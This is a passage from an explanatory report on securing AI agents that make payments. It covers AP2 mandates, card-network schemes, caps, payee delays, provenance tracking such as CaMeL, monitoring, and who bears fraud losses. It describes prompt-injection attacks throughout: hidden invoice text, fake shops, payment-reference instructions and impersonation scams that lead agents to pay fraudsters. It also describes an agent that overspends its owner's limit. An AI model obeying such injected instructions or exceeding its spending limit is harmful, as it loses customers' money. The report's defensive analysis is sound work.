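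The choice of signer in the table affects what the merchant can verify. If Maria signs with her own key, her signature is direct evidence of her approval. Otherwise the agent's provider signs after asking her in its app, and the merchant has to trust that the provider really asked. AP2 forbids the provider from letting the agent use the provider's signing key without the trusted surface, but an outside merchant can't check whether the provider follows this rule.

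Maria's bank can make the payment checks itself if it acts as the credential provider. It sees the payee and amount but normally not the basket, which AP2 keeps from payment companies for privacy. In a dispute, someone can use the matching hashes to link the basket to the payment. *Beyond the Mandate* (Aviv, Gandh and colleagues, 2026) points out that AP2 doesn't define how a card's issuer decides whether to approve the payment.

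AP2 was designed first for cards, and instant bank transfers such as Pix are on its roadmap. Suppose the fraudster in Maria's case accepts cards under the builder's name. He signs a checkout for roof repairs, the agent drafts mandates for 4,000 pounds, and Maria approves them on a trustworthy screen. Every signature and hash is valid because the false payee was in the order before anyone signed it.

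Aviv and colleagues reached the same conclusion from a systematic analysis of version 0.2. They catalogued 48 threats and rated eight of them high in at least one type of deployment. They found no complete public system to attack, so they built their own and demonstrated all eight on it. This shows that the attacks are possible, but not how often they would work against a real company. *Whispers of Wealth* (2026), a set of prompt-injection tests on an earlier version, also locates the weakness in the information that goes into a mandate.

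### What a standing mandate can't catch

A standing mandate, which AP2 calls "open", lets the agent buy later without asking again. Instead of a finished purchase, the customer signs conditions, which can name the permitted merchants, payees and products, and set a price range, total budget, frequency and period of validity. The mandate also contains the agent's public key, so another program can't use a stolen copy without the matching secret key.

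In AP2's sample, a customer allows an agent to buy one pair of limited-edition trainers from a named shop for up to 200 dollars within an hour. The agent finds them for 199 dollars and signs the purchase itself. If the merchant and payment companies enforce the customer's conditions, somebody who injects instructions into the shop's web page could at worst make the agent buy those trainers at a slightly higher price.

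Looser mandates give much less protection. Suppose Maria signs one for building materials from any shop, up to 500 pounds at a time and 2,000 pounds in total. A fake shop could sell the agent non-existent tiles for 490 pounds four times and collect 1,960 pounds, because each payment satisfies her conditions. If she named the permitted shops, payments to the fake one would fail, unless the agent had put it on the list before she signed.

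Enforcing a budget also depends on counting earlier purchases, and AP2 requires a running total. It also forbids the agent to sign overlapping purchases under one mandate, but it assigns this duty to the part that runs on the language model, which an injected instruction could mislead. AP2 only suggests that ordinary software check each purchase before the agent signs it, and it allows payment companies to reject overlapping purchases but doesn't require them to. If two companies keep separate totals, they could each approve a purchase that uses up the same budget.

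The units of a payment limit also need checking. AP2 defines the maximum for a single payment as a whole number of cents, but one of its examples gives 100.50, apparently in dollars. Another uses 20,000 to mean 200 dollars. A program that read 20,000 as dollars would set the limit 100 times too high.

Some requests can't be written as conditions that a program can check. A program can check that concert tickets cost under 1,000 dollars, but not whether the customer would consider the seats close enough to the stage. A merchant that is unsure can ask the customer to confirm. American Express plans to cover some agents' errors, but the terms in its paper *The next generation of commerce* may exclude words such as "best" or "really nice" because nobody can verify whether a purchase meets them.

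Many customers may prefer to approve each purchase. In a survey reported in PYMNTS's *EMVCo Framework Targets Consumer Intent in Agentic Payments* (2026), 56% of consumers said they would let an agent search for and compare products, but only 37% would let it authorise payments.

### The card networks' schemes

Visa, Mastercard and American Express have each designed a way to record what a customer told her agent to buy. Visa and American Express check the agent's request before they release card details, while Mastercard's design centres on a signed record that different companies can verify.

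Under the Visa Intelligent Commerce scheme, the customer authenticates her instruction with a passkey. The agent then requests card credentials for a specific amount and merchant. Visa compares this request with the customer's instruction, and later compares the merchant's charge with the agent's request. If the agent requested 80 pounds for a shop and the shop tried to charge 800, the second comparison would reveal the mismatch. Neither comparison would reveal a problem if a false advertisement had led the agent to the wrong shop and the instruction allowed any shop.

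Mastercard has published the specification for its Verifiable Intent framework for anyone to use. The FIDO Alliance, which also credits Google, says the framework puts the customer's verified identity, her instructions and the resulting transaction into one tamper-resistant record. The customer must complete a biometric step before the agent can buy.

Verifiable Intent has two modes. In "immediate" mode, the customer confirms the final details and the agent only forwards them. In "autonomous" mode, the agent acts within limits. A copy of the project's introduction on Ecosyste.ms gives three tennis balls for $5.99 as an example of an immediate purchase. In its autonomous example, the agent chooses the racket when buying a racket and some balls for under $300 from a named shop.

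American Express stores the customer's intent as a structured contract, according to its *Building Trust in AI-Powered Transactions* (2026). Before it issues a limited card credential, it checks that the intent is still valid and that the purchase meets its conditions. It also plans to let customers see and manage outstanding intents in its app, which could help someone who has forgotten that an agent still has permission to buy.

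| | Visa | Mastercard | American Express |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customer's approval | Instruction authenticated with a passkey | Instruction linked to a biometric step | Authenticated intent with conditions |
| Main safeguard | Visa compares the instruction, the agent's request and the merchant's charge | One signed record links identity, instruction and transaction | American Express checks the conditions before it issues a credential |
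| Purchases without a new approval | Within the customer's instruction | In autonomous mode, within signed limits | Within the recorded intent |
| What it can miss | A false seller that fits the instruction | The same | The same |

None of the schemes would help Maria with an ordinary bank transfer, which is how many builders want to be paid. For card payments, common standards are still at an early stage. PYMNTS reports that EMVCo, the technical body for card payments, has proposed a shared service that merchants, banks and networks could use to look up what a consumer authorised. The FIDO Alliance is developing its own standards from AP2 and Mastercard's work, in a payments group chaired by members from Mastercard and Visa.

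Other standards would identify the agent. In September 2026, Visa, Mastercard and the payments company Ant International started a joint "Know-Your-Agent" project, according to The Straits Times' *Visa, Mastercard and Ant International team up on AI agent trust framework* (2026). This could stop an unknown program from posing as a customer's agent, but it wouldn't stop a recognised agent from acting on a false invoice.

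### Customers who approve anyway

A confirmation can pass every technical test and still fail because the customer doesn't read it. Meta's executives gave this risk as a reason not to make Muse's owners approve every small action.

*Alice in Warningland* (Akhawe and Felt, 2013) analysed more than 25 million warnings shown by web browsers. Users clicked through about 70% of Chrome's warnings about insecure connections, but less than a quarter of its warnings about malware and phishing. Connection warnings often had harmless causes, which may have taught people to dismiss them. The study didn't involve payments, but it suggests that people respond to warnings when they have reason to take them seriously.

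Attackers can also wear a person down. In 2022, someone who had an Uber contractor's password kept trying to log in, and each attempt sent an approval request to the contractor's phone. The contractor eventually accepted one. An agent that keeps proposing the same payment after a refusal could have a similar effect, even if nobody designed it to, so the bank should block repeated requests.

Asking customers to approve fewer payments can be safer, because they may read each request more carefully. As a hypothetical example, suppose an agent requests 1,000 approvals a year, one of them fraudulent, and the customer reads one in ten properly. She has a 10% chance of catching the fraud. If the bank asks only about the 20 riskiest payments and she reads half of them properly, her chance rises to 50%, as long as the fraudulent payment is among the 20. For this reason, a bank should ask only about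 new payees, changed account numbers and unusually large sums.

Some victims read the payment details and approve them because they believe the fraudster. In 2018 a British customer, Fiona Philipp, sent 700,000 pounds to accounts in the United Arab Emirates after a fraudster convinced her and her husband that they were protecting their savings. Barclays phoned her before making the payments, and she confirmed that she wanted to go ahead. The bank therefore had the right person's approval for the actual payee and amount.

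A better screen might not have helped her, because fraudsters prepare victims for the bank's questions and may tell them to distrust its staff. A specific warning, such as "the police will never ask you to move money", is more likely to work than "beware of fraud". If the warning fails, the remaining protection is a cap on the payment or a delay that gives the victim time to speak to someone else.

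### People who can't use the app

The most secure ways to confirm a payment are mostly designed for customers with a smartphone and a screen they can read. Visa normally requires a passkey on the customer's device. If the customer can't set one up, the agent can't create a purchase instruction unless Visa has approved that company's product to work without one. Customers can verify themselves through a phone call or customer service during set-up, but they still need to create a passkey afterwards.

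Voice agents could be most useful to some of the people this excludes, such as a customer who can't hold a phone steady or a blind customer without a smartphone. Many blind people do use smartphones with a program that reads the screen aloud, so for them a well-built banking app may be enough. Others need a different route:

- The bank can call a landline on file, have ordinary software read out the payee's name and the amount, and ask for a PIN on the keypad. India's phone payments already combine a call with a PIN. The customer never has to say the PIN aloud, but malware or a compromised line could still capture it.
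- A card reader with large buttons and spoken output can produce a code for one payment without a smartphone. It suits people who can handle a small device and type account numbers.
- The customer can set up regular payees in a branch or with trained staff, and later pay only those by voice. In the example, the agent could pay Maria's builder at 4417 but not at 9082.
- A relative or carer can approve new payees as a second person. This protects against strangers but gives the helper power over the account, so the customer must be able to choose who it is and change her mind.

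The restricted list of payees is probably the best of these for a bank's voice agent, because the customer doesn't have to spot a wrong number during a call. It works badly for unexpected bills, which would still need a member of staff.

A bank should set up the alternative to the app before the customer needs it, with proper proof of identity, and record it on her account. If callers can avoid the app just by saying they can't see the screen, thieves will say so too. The Instagram thieves similarly exploited a recovery process meant for people who were locked out. If a customer has registered a landline and a PIN, the agent should use them every time and accept no substitute during the call.

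## Limits, delays and restricted access

Some attempts to deceive an agent will succeed, even with a capable model and a good confirmation screen. *Bounded Agents* (2026) cites a contest in which attackers got all 13 leading models tested to follow some injected instructions. Success rates ranged from 0.5% to 8.5% over 272,000 attacks. A bank should therefore assume that its agent will sometimes follow a thief's instructions, and limit what it can do before somebody stops it.

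### Rules outside the model

A bank could write "never send more than 250 pounds a day" in its agent's instructions. The model would then weigh that sentence against everything the caller says, including a claim that the bank raised the limit this morning. The bank can instead put the rule in the program that receives the tool call:

allow the payment only if (amount + total already sent today) ≤ 250 pounds

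The program only does a sum. It never reads the conversation, so a sad story or a hidden instruction can't change the result.

The agent also mustn't have a tool that raises the limit, as the theft from Grok's wallet showed. Lowering a limit is harmless, so a bank could let customers do it by voice. *The Same Zero* (Yin, 2026) describes a similar system called Progent, which accepts any change that narrows an agent's permissions but requires approval for a change that widens them.

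In *aiAuthZ*, Kodathala (2026) put the rules on a separate machine, where the agent cannot read or change them. The rules specify which tools each user may call, how often, and with which recipients. Kodathala tested 15 models on eight attacks based on real incidents. Among the fully tested models, refusal rates ranged from 38% to 100%, and the most expensive model refused only half the attacks. With the rules in place, no attack succeeded on any model, and each check took at most 0.03 milliseconds.

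Kodathala also tested the rules on the banking part of AgentDojo, a standard test in which agents encounter injected instructions while doing simulated tasks. The rules blocked all seven tool calls that attackers had induced, but they also blocked one genuine first payment to a new payee.

Such rules don't protect an account if the agent can bypass them. When Kodathala left an agent's built-in tools switched on, the model used those tools and never consulted the rules. A personal agent that can open a browser and log in to the bank's website can similarly bypass any limit the agent's provider sets, so the bank needs its own limits.

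Yin compared two pairs of defences. The first was a warning in the model's instructions and a keyword filter. The second was a program that checked the system's own records for the customer's approval, and another that restricted recipients and other details. Both pairs stopped every attack in 30 malicious scenarios, but the warning and filter also blocked all 20 genuine tasks, while the two programs blocked none.

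Yin then let the attacker rewrite failed attacks. By the seventh round, attacks had got past the keyword filter in 83% of cases. The model proposed the harmful action just as often with the approval check in use, but the check stopped it every time because the attacker couldn't write to the records. On AgentDojo's banking tasks, the two programs let through 0.5% of attacks, all because of a gap in their rules on passwords. A bank would leave the same gap if it limited payments but forgot to limit account changes.

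### What a cap does to a thief's profit

As an illustration, suppose each attempt to deceive an agent has a 17% chance of success, roughly GPT-6's rate on the Chinese tasks in *SEA*, and that attempts are independent. The chance that at least one of ten succeeds is

1 − 0.83^10 ≈ 84%

A cap of 250 pounds limits the loss on each account. But if each attempt costs the thief one pound and 17% succeed, he still earns an average of 0.17 × 250 − 1 = 41.50 pounds per attempt. To make attempts unprofitable, the bank would have to set the cap below six pounds, which would block most genuine payments.

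The table adds other controls. In it, a thief makes up to ten attempts on an account holding 5,000 pounds and stops once he has the money. The rows with a delay assume that the customer cancels four out of five wrongful payments in time, and that the bank then shuts the thief out. All the figures are illustrative.

| Controls | Chance of a theft | Thief's average profit |
|---|---|---|
| None | 84% | £4,219 |
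| Cap of £250 | 84% | £206 |
| Cap, and a lock after three attempts | 43% | £105 |
| Cap, and a delay for new payees | 17% | £37 |
| All three | 9% | £19 |

The thief makes money in every row, so these controls reduce customers' losses but don't give him a reason to stop. That changes if attempts become more expensive. If he had to buy each customer's stolen details for 20 pounds, he would lose about a pound per account against all three controls together, but would still make 186 pounds per account against the cap alone.

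Real attempts aren't independent. A story that fails once may keep failing on the same model, which helps the bank. But an attacker who learns from refusals does better over time, as Yin's attacker did.

The bank also has to count attempts across accounts, because a thief who tries twice on each of 1,000 accounts never triggers a lock that requires three failures on one account. Anybody could fail three times on purpose to shut out a customer, so the lock should block payments and account changes by phone but leave the customer's app working. Attempt limits do little against instructions written in a payment reference, because the bank has no failed attempt to count when the agent ignores them.

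### Caps, payee lists and waiting periods

| Control | What it stops | What still gets through |
|---|---|---|
| Cap per payment | One large theft | Many small ones |
| Cap per day or month | A large theft split into small payments | A loss up to the cap on each account |
| Approved payees only | Payments to strangers | Wrong amounts, or a thief already on the list |
| Wait before paying a new payee | Thefts that the customer notices in time | Thefts that nobody notices |
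| Payment freeze after a change of contact details | Quick use of a hijacked phone number | A patient thief |
| Limit on attempts | Trying stories until one works | One try on each of many accounts |

A daily cap needs a monthly cap too, because 250 pounds a day adds up to 3,500 pounds if nobody notices for two weeks. India combines limits this way for people who send cash without a bank account. They can send up to 5,000 rupees (about 50 euros) at a time through channels such as cash machines, and 25,000 rupees a month, according to Prokerala's *RBI issues consolidated domestic money transfer rules* (2026). Providers must also run velocity checks, which look for too many payments in a short time.

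Among personal agents, Muse's single-use cards act as a very tight cap. The EU's new regulation will let bank customers set their own limits.

A list of approved payees is stronger than a cap, but it also blocks legitimate payments to new payees, such as a first rent payment to a new landlord. The law firm AMLEGALS warns that fraudsters could exploit such lists. They might, for example, persuade a customer to approve a payee before asking for any money. The bank should therefore prevent the agent from adding payees by itself and impose a waiting period on each new one.

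In April 2026 India's central bank, the Reserve Bank of India (RBI), proposed a one-hour delay on transfers above 10,000 rupees to new payees. In 2025 Indians reported 2.8 million cases of fraud in which victims sent the money themselves, with losses of over 229 billion rupees, according to Outlook Business' *RBI Proposes 1-Hour Delay for Transactions Above ₹10,000 to Fight Digital Fraud*. The average loss was about 82,000 rupees per case, far above the proposed threshold.

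Under the RBI's proposal, a customer's bank would debit the money provisionally, and the customer could cancel within the hour (Business Today, 2026). Payments to previously approved payees would still go through at once. Customers could skip the delay for an urgent payment after an extra check, according to Republic World's *RBI Proposes 1-Hour Cooling-Off Period for Digital Transfers Over ₹10,000*. People aged 70 or over would wait 24 hours for payments above 50,000 rupees.

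An hour's delay helps only if a warning reaches the real customer in time, and she won't see one sent at three in the morning. Any way to skip the delay also needs protection, because a thief will always say that his payment is urgent. The customer should have to request the exception in the bank's app, outside the conversation with the agent.

The April proposals also covered the accounts that receive stolen money. Accounts whose owners hadn't passed fuller identity checks might be limited to, for example, 2.5 million rupees a year in incoming payments, according to Moneylife's *RBI’s Proposed Digital Payment Safeguards*. Such a limit restricts the thief however he deceived the agent, though he can spread the money over more accounts.

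Deccan Chronicle's *RBI Proposes ‘Trusted Person’ Approval For Online Fund Transfers* (2026) reports that the RBI had dropped the mandatory delay by November. Under the new draft, customers could choose to require a trusted person's approval, within one hour, for transfers above a limit they set. Banks would also have to offer a "Stop Switch" that immediately blocks outgoing payments. Free Press Journal's *RBI Proposes 'Stop Switch' To Block Digital Banking Debits Instantly* (2026) gives 1 July 2027 as the planned start.

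The switch would suit a customer who suspects something has misled her agent, because she could stop the payments first and look for the cause later. But recurring payments are exempt, so a thief who had already got the agent to set one up might still receive the money.

Caps and payee delays don't stop a thief from changing the customer's phone number and receiving her warnings. After any such change, the bank should send a notice to the old number and block payments to new payees for a day or two. It can still allow payments to known payees, so that a customer who really has lost her phone can pay her rent.

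### Keeping records away from the model

Query-only access puts a program between the model and the customer's records. When a caller gives a passcode, the agent passes it to the program, which returns only "match" or "no match". If a customer asks what she spent on groceries last month, the program adds up the payments and returns only the total. The model never sees the stored passcode or the full list of transactions, so it can't reveal them.

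Li and colleagues tested this design in *Aegis*. It stopped identity bypass and data leaks but did not prevent forbidden credit limit increases, so the program that changes a limit has to enforce the bank's rules itself. The bank should also restrict the number of queries, or a thief who passes the identity check could piece together the records one answer at a time.

The same design protects the agent from outside text. Blue41 recommends leaving transaction descriptions out of the model's input unless the question requires them. A customer who asks for her balance would then not expose the agent to an instruction in the description of a two-cent payment. If she asks what the payment was for, the model still has to read the description.

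A bank can therefore have one agent read invoices, without the ability to send money, and another make payments without opening invoices. But this separation may not protect the bank once the agents talk to each other. In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) studied systems in which a coordinating agent gives orders to several others. If the coordinator asks the reading agent for the contents of an invoice and copies the answer into its order to the paying agent, the paying agent treats the whole order as coming from its user, including any instruction hidden in the invoice.

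The powers also have to be divided in the right place. Peters-Gill and colleagues split AgentDojo's banking tools between one agent for files, one for passwords and personal details, and one for transactions. The transactions agent both reads the payment history and sends money, so without other protection, an instruction in a payment reference would go straight to an agent that can act on it.

### Tracking where a payee came from

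CaMeL, a design from Google DeepMind, labels each piece of data with its source and checks the label before using the data in a tool call. Recall Maria, whose builder's real account ends in 4417, while the account on the false invoice ends in 9082. If she asks her agent to pay the builder's invoice, CaMeL could work like this:

1. A planning model reads only Maria's request. It writes a short program that opens the invoice, extracts the amount, finds the builder among her saved payees and sends the money.
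2. A second model, which has no tools, reads the invoice and returns the amount. A hidden instruction can make it return a false amount but can't add a step to the program.
3. Ordinary software runs the program and records the source of every value, including values calculated from other values.
4. Before the payment, the software checks those sources against the bank's rules.

Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLoT*, write a suitable rule for payments in formal logic:

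AG(call_send_money ⇒ ¬(recipient_tainted ∨ amount_tainted))

"AG" means at every point in every possible run of the program. The rule allows a payment only if neither the recipient nor the amount comes from an untrusted source. CaMeLoT checks the program against this rule before any tool runs, so it can reject a program that breaks the rule and ask the model for a new one.

This rule blocks a payment to 9082 because the number came from the invoice. It accepts the number 4417, as long as the agent can't edit the list of saved payees. But the amount, 4,000 pounds, also came from the invoice, so the agent can't pay even the real builder until Maria states or approves that amount.

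Some requests require outside data. *The LLMbda Calculus* (Garby, Gordon and Sands, 2026) gives the example of finding a friend's payment details on a website and sending the friend 50 dollars. The paper's agent, RANDORI, can mark such data as acceptable, but it must decide to do so while writing its plan, before it has read anything from outside.

They also explain that the risk is lower when outside data can only influence which item the agent picks from a short list. If an invoice can only affect which of Maria's three saved payees the agent pays, a fraudster can at worst make it pay the wrong one.

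### Security and lost usefulness

*Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security*, a 2025 overview, says that CaMeL stops nearly all of AgentDojo's attacks with comparable task performance. Later tests confirmed the security but found a much larger loss of task performance when CaMeL enforced its rules on data. In *SecureClaw* (2026), CaMeL completed 29 of 97 ordinary tasks, while the paper's own design completed 59. The table adds results from *Kairos* (2026), which proposes another system for checking agents' actions, and from *The LLMbda Calculus*.

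| Test | Design | Successful attacks | Ordinary tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| *SecureClaw*, all AgentDojo tasks | CaMeL | 0% | 29.9% |
| *Kairos*, all AgentDojo tasks | CaMeL | 0.4% | 40.4% |
| | Progent | 5.4% | 82.1% |
| | Kairos | 1.3% | 84.6% |
| *The LLMbda Calculus*, banking tasks, GPT-5.2 | CaMeL with its rules on | 0% | 37.5% |
| | CaMeL with its rules off | 0.4% | 66.7% |
| | RANDORI | 0.5% | 75.0% |

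RANDORI looks best for banking, since it completed twice as many tasks as the full version of CaMeL and stopped nearly as many attacks. But the banking test has only 16 different tasks, and completion rates are uncertain by about 20 percentage points either way. The attacks were also fixed in advance, so a fraudster who studied RANDORI might find data that it accepts too readily.

These restrictions seem to reduce performance less in more capable models. Peters-Gill and colleagues found that CaMeL lowered performance on simulated industrial maintenance tasks by an average of 21.6 percentage points across five models, but by only 13.4 across the two strongest, GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5. They had switched off CaMeL's rules on data, however, so a bank that needs those rules should expect a larger drop.

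On a version of AgentDojo, attacks succeeded an average of 12.9% of the time without CaMeL and 0.2% when each agent used it separately. No attacks succeeded when the agents also sent instructions and outside data to each other through separate channels. Most of the improvement came from older models, since GPT-5.5 resisted every attack without CaMeL and Fable 5 resisted all but 1.5%.

*PACE* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports a much smaller loss of usefulness, at most three percentage points on full benchmarks. The system turns the user's request into a permission with a purpose, a budget and an expiry date, and checks every tool call against it just before execution. None of 30 attacks that adapted to the defence succeeded, but with so few attempts, the true success rate could still be around 10%. The tested version can also restore some calls that one of its checks has blocked, so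 the paper's strictest security proofs don't fully cover it.

These tests all used text. CaMeL treats the user's request as trustworthy, so it can't protect a voice agent from a cloned voice or a tampered speech recogniser. In both cases, the planning model receives the false request as if it came from the customer.

### Monitoring and transfer to staff

Monitoring can catch some harmful actions that the rules allow. Blue41 looks for departures from an assistant's usual behaviour, such as unexpected links, data sources or tool calls. *Agent-Sentry* (2026) describes a system that blocks tool calls unlike those in known legitimate runs. The system relies on the agent to report where each detail came from, but a deceived agent may report the wrong source.

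A theft often looks like one of the agent's ordinary tasks. In 78% of one group of difficult cases in *Bounded Agents*, the attacker wanted the same type of action as the user. For example, paying a thief and paying a new plumber both involve a first payment to a stranger, so the bank learns more from the payee's name and history than from the agent's behaviour.

Telling a customer's personal agent from a thief's is even harder. Both may log in with the customer's password from an unfamiliar computer and work faster than a person could. Suppose that in one month 5,000 customers start using such agents, and thieves use agents to break into 50 accounts. An alarm that flags every automated login would catch all 50 break-ins, but 99% of its flags would be for honest customers.

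Banks could reduce this problem by giving each agent its own login, linked to the customer but with lower limits. An automated login with the customer's personal password would then be a warning sign.

Li and colleagues recommend passing risky calls to a human clerk. The agent should lose access to its payment tools as soon as the handover starts, so that the caller can't keep trying to deceive it while waiting. The clerk needs the recording and the list of tool calls as well as the agent's summary, because a caller who has misled the agent has also influenced the summary.

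The clerk should repeat the identity check too. Staff can usually do more than the agent, so a thief may ask to be transferred to them, and callers in the SIM-swap study got past staff easily. A large payment to a new payee should face the same delay whether a clerk or the agent enters it.

### Choosing which payments to slow down

A bank can estimate whether a delay is worth the inconvenience. Suppose its customers make 100,000 first payments to new payees each week, of which 100 are frauds averaging 1,000 pounds. If a one-hour delay stops half the losses, it saves 50,000 pounds and holds up 99,900 genuine payments. That is about 50 pence saved for each genuine payment delayed, which is less than many customers would pay to avoid the wait.

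If the delay applies only to payments above 250 pounds, it holds up 20,000 genuine payments and keeps nine tenths of the saving, or about 2.25 pounds for each genuine payment delayed. The threshold therefore makes the delay easier to justify, though thieves will start asking for amounts just below it.

Averages don't show how limits and delays affect customers in an emergency. A customer whose car has broken down abroad may need to pay an unknown garage that evening, and her agent can't prove that the garage exists. She should be able to approve the payment in the app or reach a member of staff at night. If the bank offers neither, she may give the agent her full login next time, which would remove the limits altogether.

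A bank's own agent can still do a lot under strict limits, since most household payments go to the same few companies. The limits restrict a personal agent more, because it is supposed to find new sellers. If its owner has to approve every unfamiliar shop, the agent can still compare prices and fill the basket, but it can't buy concert tickets that go on sale while she is asleep unless she has signed a standing mandate for them.

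## Who bears the loss when an agent pays a fraudster

In Britain, the EU and the United States, a refund for a payment made by a deceived agent depends mainly on whether the customer authorised it. If a thief uses her stolen card details, she hasn't authorised the payment, and her bank must normally refund her. If a fraudster tricks her into sending the money herself, the payment still counts as authorised. This is called authorised push payment (APP) fraud, and many victims have no legal right to a refund.

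Fiona Philipp, who sent 700,000 pounds abroad on a fraudster's instructions, sued Barclays for failing to stop her. In 2023 the UK Supreme Court ruled that a bank has no duty to question payments that a customer has herself clearly authorised.

The distinction assumes that a person, either the customer or a thief, decided to make the payment. When an agent pays, the customer may have wanted it to pay people for her but not have chosen this payment, and the fraudster may never have deceived her.

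### The invoice with altered bank details

The security think tank RUSI gives a hypothetical example in *AI is Becoming a Fraud Intermediary. Are Payment Rules Ready?*, published in December 2026. A very small business lets an AI agent pay routine invoices below 1,000 pounds. A fraudster emails an invoice with hidden text that tells the agent to use new bank details. The agent pays the fraudster without the owner clicking on anything or ever seeing the payment.

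Britain's Payment Services Regulations 2017 entitle the agent's owner to a refund if the payment was unauthorised. Under regulation 67, a payment is authorised only if the payer consented to it, but she can consent in advance without approving each one. The bank can therefore argue that she consented when she set up the agent. She can reply that she agreed to pay her suppliers, not anyone a hidden instruction might name. As RUSI points out, permission to pay existing suppliers at verified accounts is different from permission to choose recipients, and the rules don't make clear which of these an owner gives. Her case would be stronger if she had given the agent a fixed list of payees or signed a mandate that named them.

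She could instead claim under Britain's compulsory reimbursement scheme for APP fraud, which began in October 2024 and covers consumers, charities and very small businesses. Banks must refund up to 85,000 pounds within five days for payments sent through the Faster Payments system, according to Sakharova in *The PSR's new fraud refund rules*. The scheme doesn't cover card purchases or payments abroad, so it wouldn't have helped Philipp. It also requires the fraudster to "manipulate, deceive or persuade a consumer", whereas the fraudster in RUSI's example deceived a program.

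There is a good argument that the scheme should cover this payment anyway. A business can be deceived only through whoever acts for it, and if the fraudster had fooled the owner's bookkeeper, most people would say he had deceived the business. But a bookkeeper is a person, and it isn't settled whether the law can treat a model's mistake as the owner's mistaken belief.

The business's loss on a 900-pound invoice depends on how the payment is classified. If the payment is unauthorised, the business normally bears at most 35 pounds. If it is APP fraud, the bank may deduct up to 100 pounds from the reimbursement. If it is neither, the business could lose the full 900 pounds.

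### A cloned voice deceives the bank's agent

Suppose a thief clones a customer's voice, calls her bank's voice agent and sends himself 2,000 pounds. She has a strong claim everywhere, because she took no part in the payment.

In Britain and the EU, a bank must refund a customer for a payment she didn't authorise by the end of the next working day, unless it suspects her of fraud. If the bank disputes the claim, it has to prove that she authorised the payment, and a record of a matching voice isn't necessarily enough. The bank can refuse if she was grossly negligent with her credentials, but leaving a voicemail greeting that a thief can copy hardly counts as gross negligence. If the bank skipped strong customer authentication where the law required it, she owes nothing unless she acted fraudulently. The uncertainty over whether a call to a voice agent counts as a telephone order therefore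 affects refunds as well as security.

In the United States, Regulation E protects consumers who make electronic transfers. It defines an unauthorised transfer as one that someone other than the consumer starts without actual authority and that doesn't benefit her. A transfer started by a thief's call fits this definition. If the thief used stolen login details, the consumer loses at most $50 if she reports the theft within two business days of learning of it, and up to $500 if she reports it later. Her losses can be larger if she doesn't report a payment within 60 days of the statement that shows it. The bank can't increase these amounts even if she was careless.

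Regulation E excludes some one-off transfers ordered by telephone, but not those made under a written plan. Under its official commentary, a published description of a telephone transfer service is such a plan, so a bank that advertises its voice agent would struggle to rely on the exclusion. American businesses have less protection because Regulation E doesn't cover them. If the bank followed an agreed and commercially reasonable security procedure in good faith, the business often bears the loss.

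The customer's main difficulty may be proving that she didn't authorise the payment. She says she never called, but the bank has a recording that sounds like her. If a tampered speech recogniser added the transfer to a genuine call, as in the attack that Krčo and colleagues tested, the payment is also unauthorised, but she would probably need the original audio of the call to show it.

### A personal agent is persuaded to pay

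Suppose a customer's personal agent is allowed to pay her bills and help her family. A scammer poses as her mother and talks the agent into sending 2,000 pounds for hospital fees, as scammers did in the *SEA* tests.

Her claim is much weaker than in the cloned-voice case, because she gave the agent permission to pay and this payment looks like the kind she had in mind. In Britain, as with the owner in RUSI's example, the bank can say both that she authorised the payment and that nobody deceived her.

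She might be better off if the agent had asked her to approve the transfer and she had approved it without checking. The fraudster would then have deceived a person, through what the agent told her, and the APP scheme would probably cover her. An agent that pays without asking may therefore leave its owner with less protection than one that asks first.

The EU's current law, PSD2, has no general refund for authorised payments. Its planned replacement, the PSR, adds a refund for impersonation fraud, but only when the fraudster poses as the customer's own bank, as DLA Piper's *PSD3 and PSR* (2026) explains. It would not cover a scammer who poses as the customer's mother or a supplier. Even when the scammer poses as the bank, the refund is for consumers he manipulated, so a payment by a manipulated agent would raise the same question as in Britain.

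Americans have no general right to a refund for a payment they were tricked into making. If the agent used login details that its owner gave it, the owner also faces an exception in Regulation E.

### An agent with the password overspends

Suppose a customer gives her agent her bank password and tells it to spend up to 1,500 dollars on a boiler, and the agent spends 1,900. Nobody committed fraud, but she never agreed to the extra 400.

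Under Regulation E, a transfer isn't unauthorised if the consumer gave the person who made it the means of access, unless she had already told the bank that this person may no longer make transfers. The official commentary applies this exception even if the person exceeds her instructions, and gives a family member and a co-worker as examples. On this reading, she bears the extra 400 dollars. Beliūnas (2026), in *Banks are locking out AI Agents and shifting the losses to customers*, describes the effect as turning a shared password into a transfer of liability.

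She might argue that software isn't a person, so the exception doesn't apply. PYMNTS's *AI Agents Can Move Money, But They Can’t Pay for Their Mistakes* (2026) confirms that American law can't hold an agent itself responsible. But she would still bear the loss if a court treated the company that runs the agent as the person she gave access to, or treated the agent as her tool and the payment as her own.

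In November 2026, Citi (2026) added a section on outside agents to its online agreement. If a customer gives an agent her login, Citi will treat whatever the agent does as "authorized by You", according to Digital Royalty's *US Banks Put AI Agent Losses on Customers* (2026). If the login later leaks to other people or agents, Citi will treat their actions as authorized too. PNC changed its terms the same month, and Citizens warned its customers by email. Wells Fargo also updated its terms, according to PYMNTS's *Wells Fargo Tells Customers They Are Responsible for AI Agents* (2026). The principle is older than AI agents. Citi's terms for a Macy's store card already made customers pay for transactions by anyone they let use the account.

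Citi's clause on leaks goes further than Regulation E seems to allow. A thief who steals the login from the agent's provider didn't get it from the customer, and the official commentary treats transfers by someone who obtained access through fraud or robbery as unauthorised. The law behind Regulation E also prevents a bank from removing a consumer's rights by contract. Citi may therefore be able to hold a customer liable for her agent's overspending but not for a later theft. Regulators are examining whether banks are treating customers unfairly, according to PYMNTS's *Regulators Take Closer Look at Banks’ Agentic AI Policies* (2026), and lawyers interviewed for Law360's *AI Agents Raise Stakes For Banks As Legal Fights Loom* expect lawsuits.

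In Britain and the EU, a customer who gave an outside agent her password and set a payment limit could argue that she consented only to payments within that limit, so anything above it was unauthorised. But the bank could reply that she deliberately broke her duty to protect her password, which can make her liable for the whole loss. Digital Royalty reviewed the terms of nine British accounts and found that none mentioned outside agents. This leaves customers without a clear warning, though it doesn't give them permission to share a password.

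The table shows the likely results for a consumer who pays by bank transfer.

| Case | Britain | EU | United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloned voice deceives the bank's agent | Refund | Refund | Refund, less a small amount if she reports it promptly |
| Personal agent is persuaded to pay | Uncertain | Unlikely, even under the PSR | Unlikely |
| Agent with the password overspends | Uncertain, and sharing the password counts against her | As in Britain | Customer bears the loss until she withdraws the agent's permission |

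### Purchases by card

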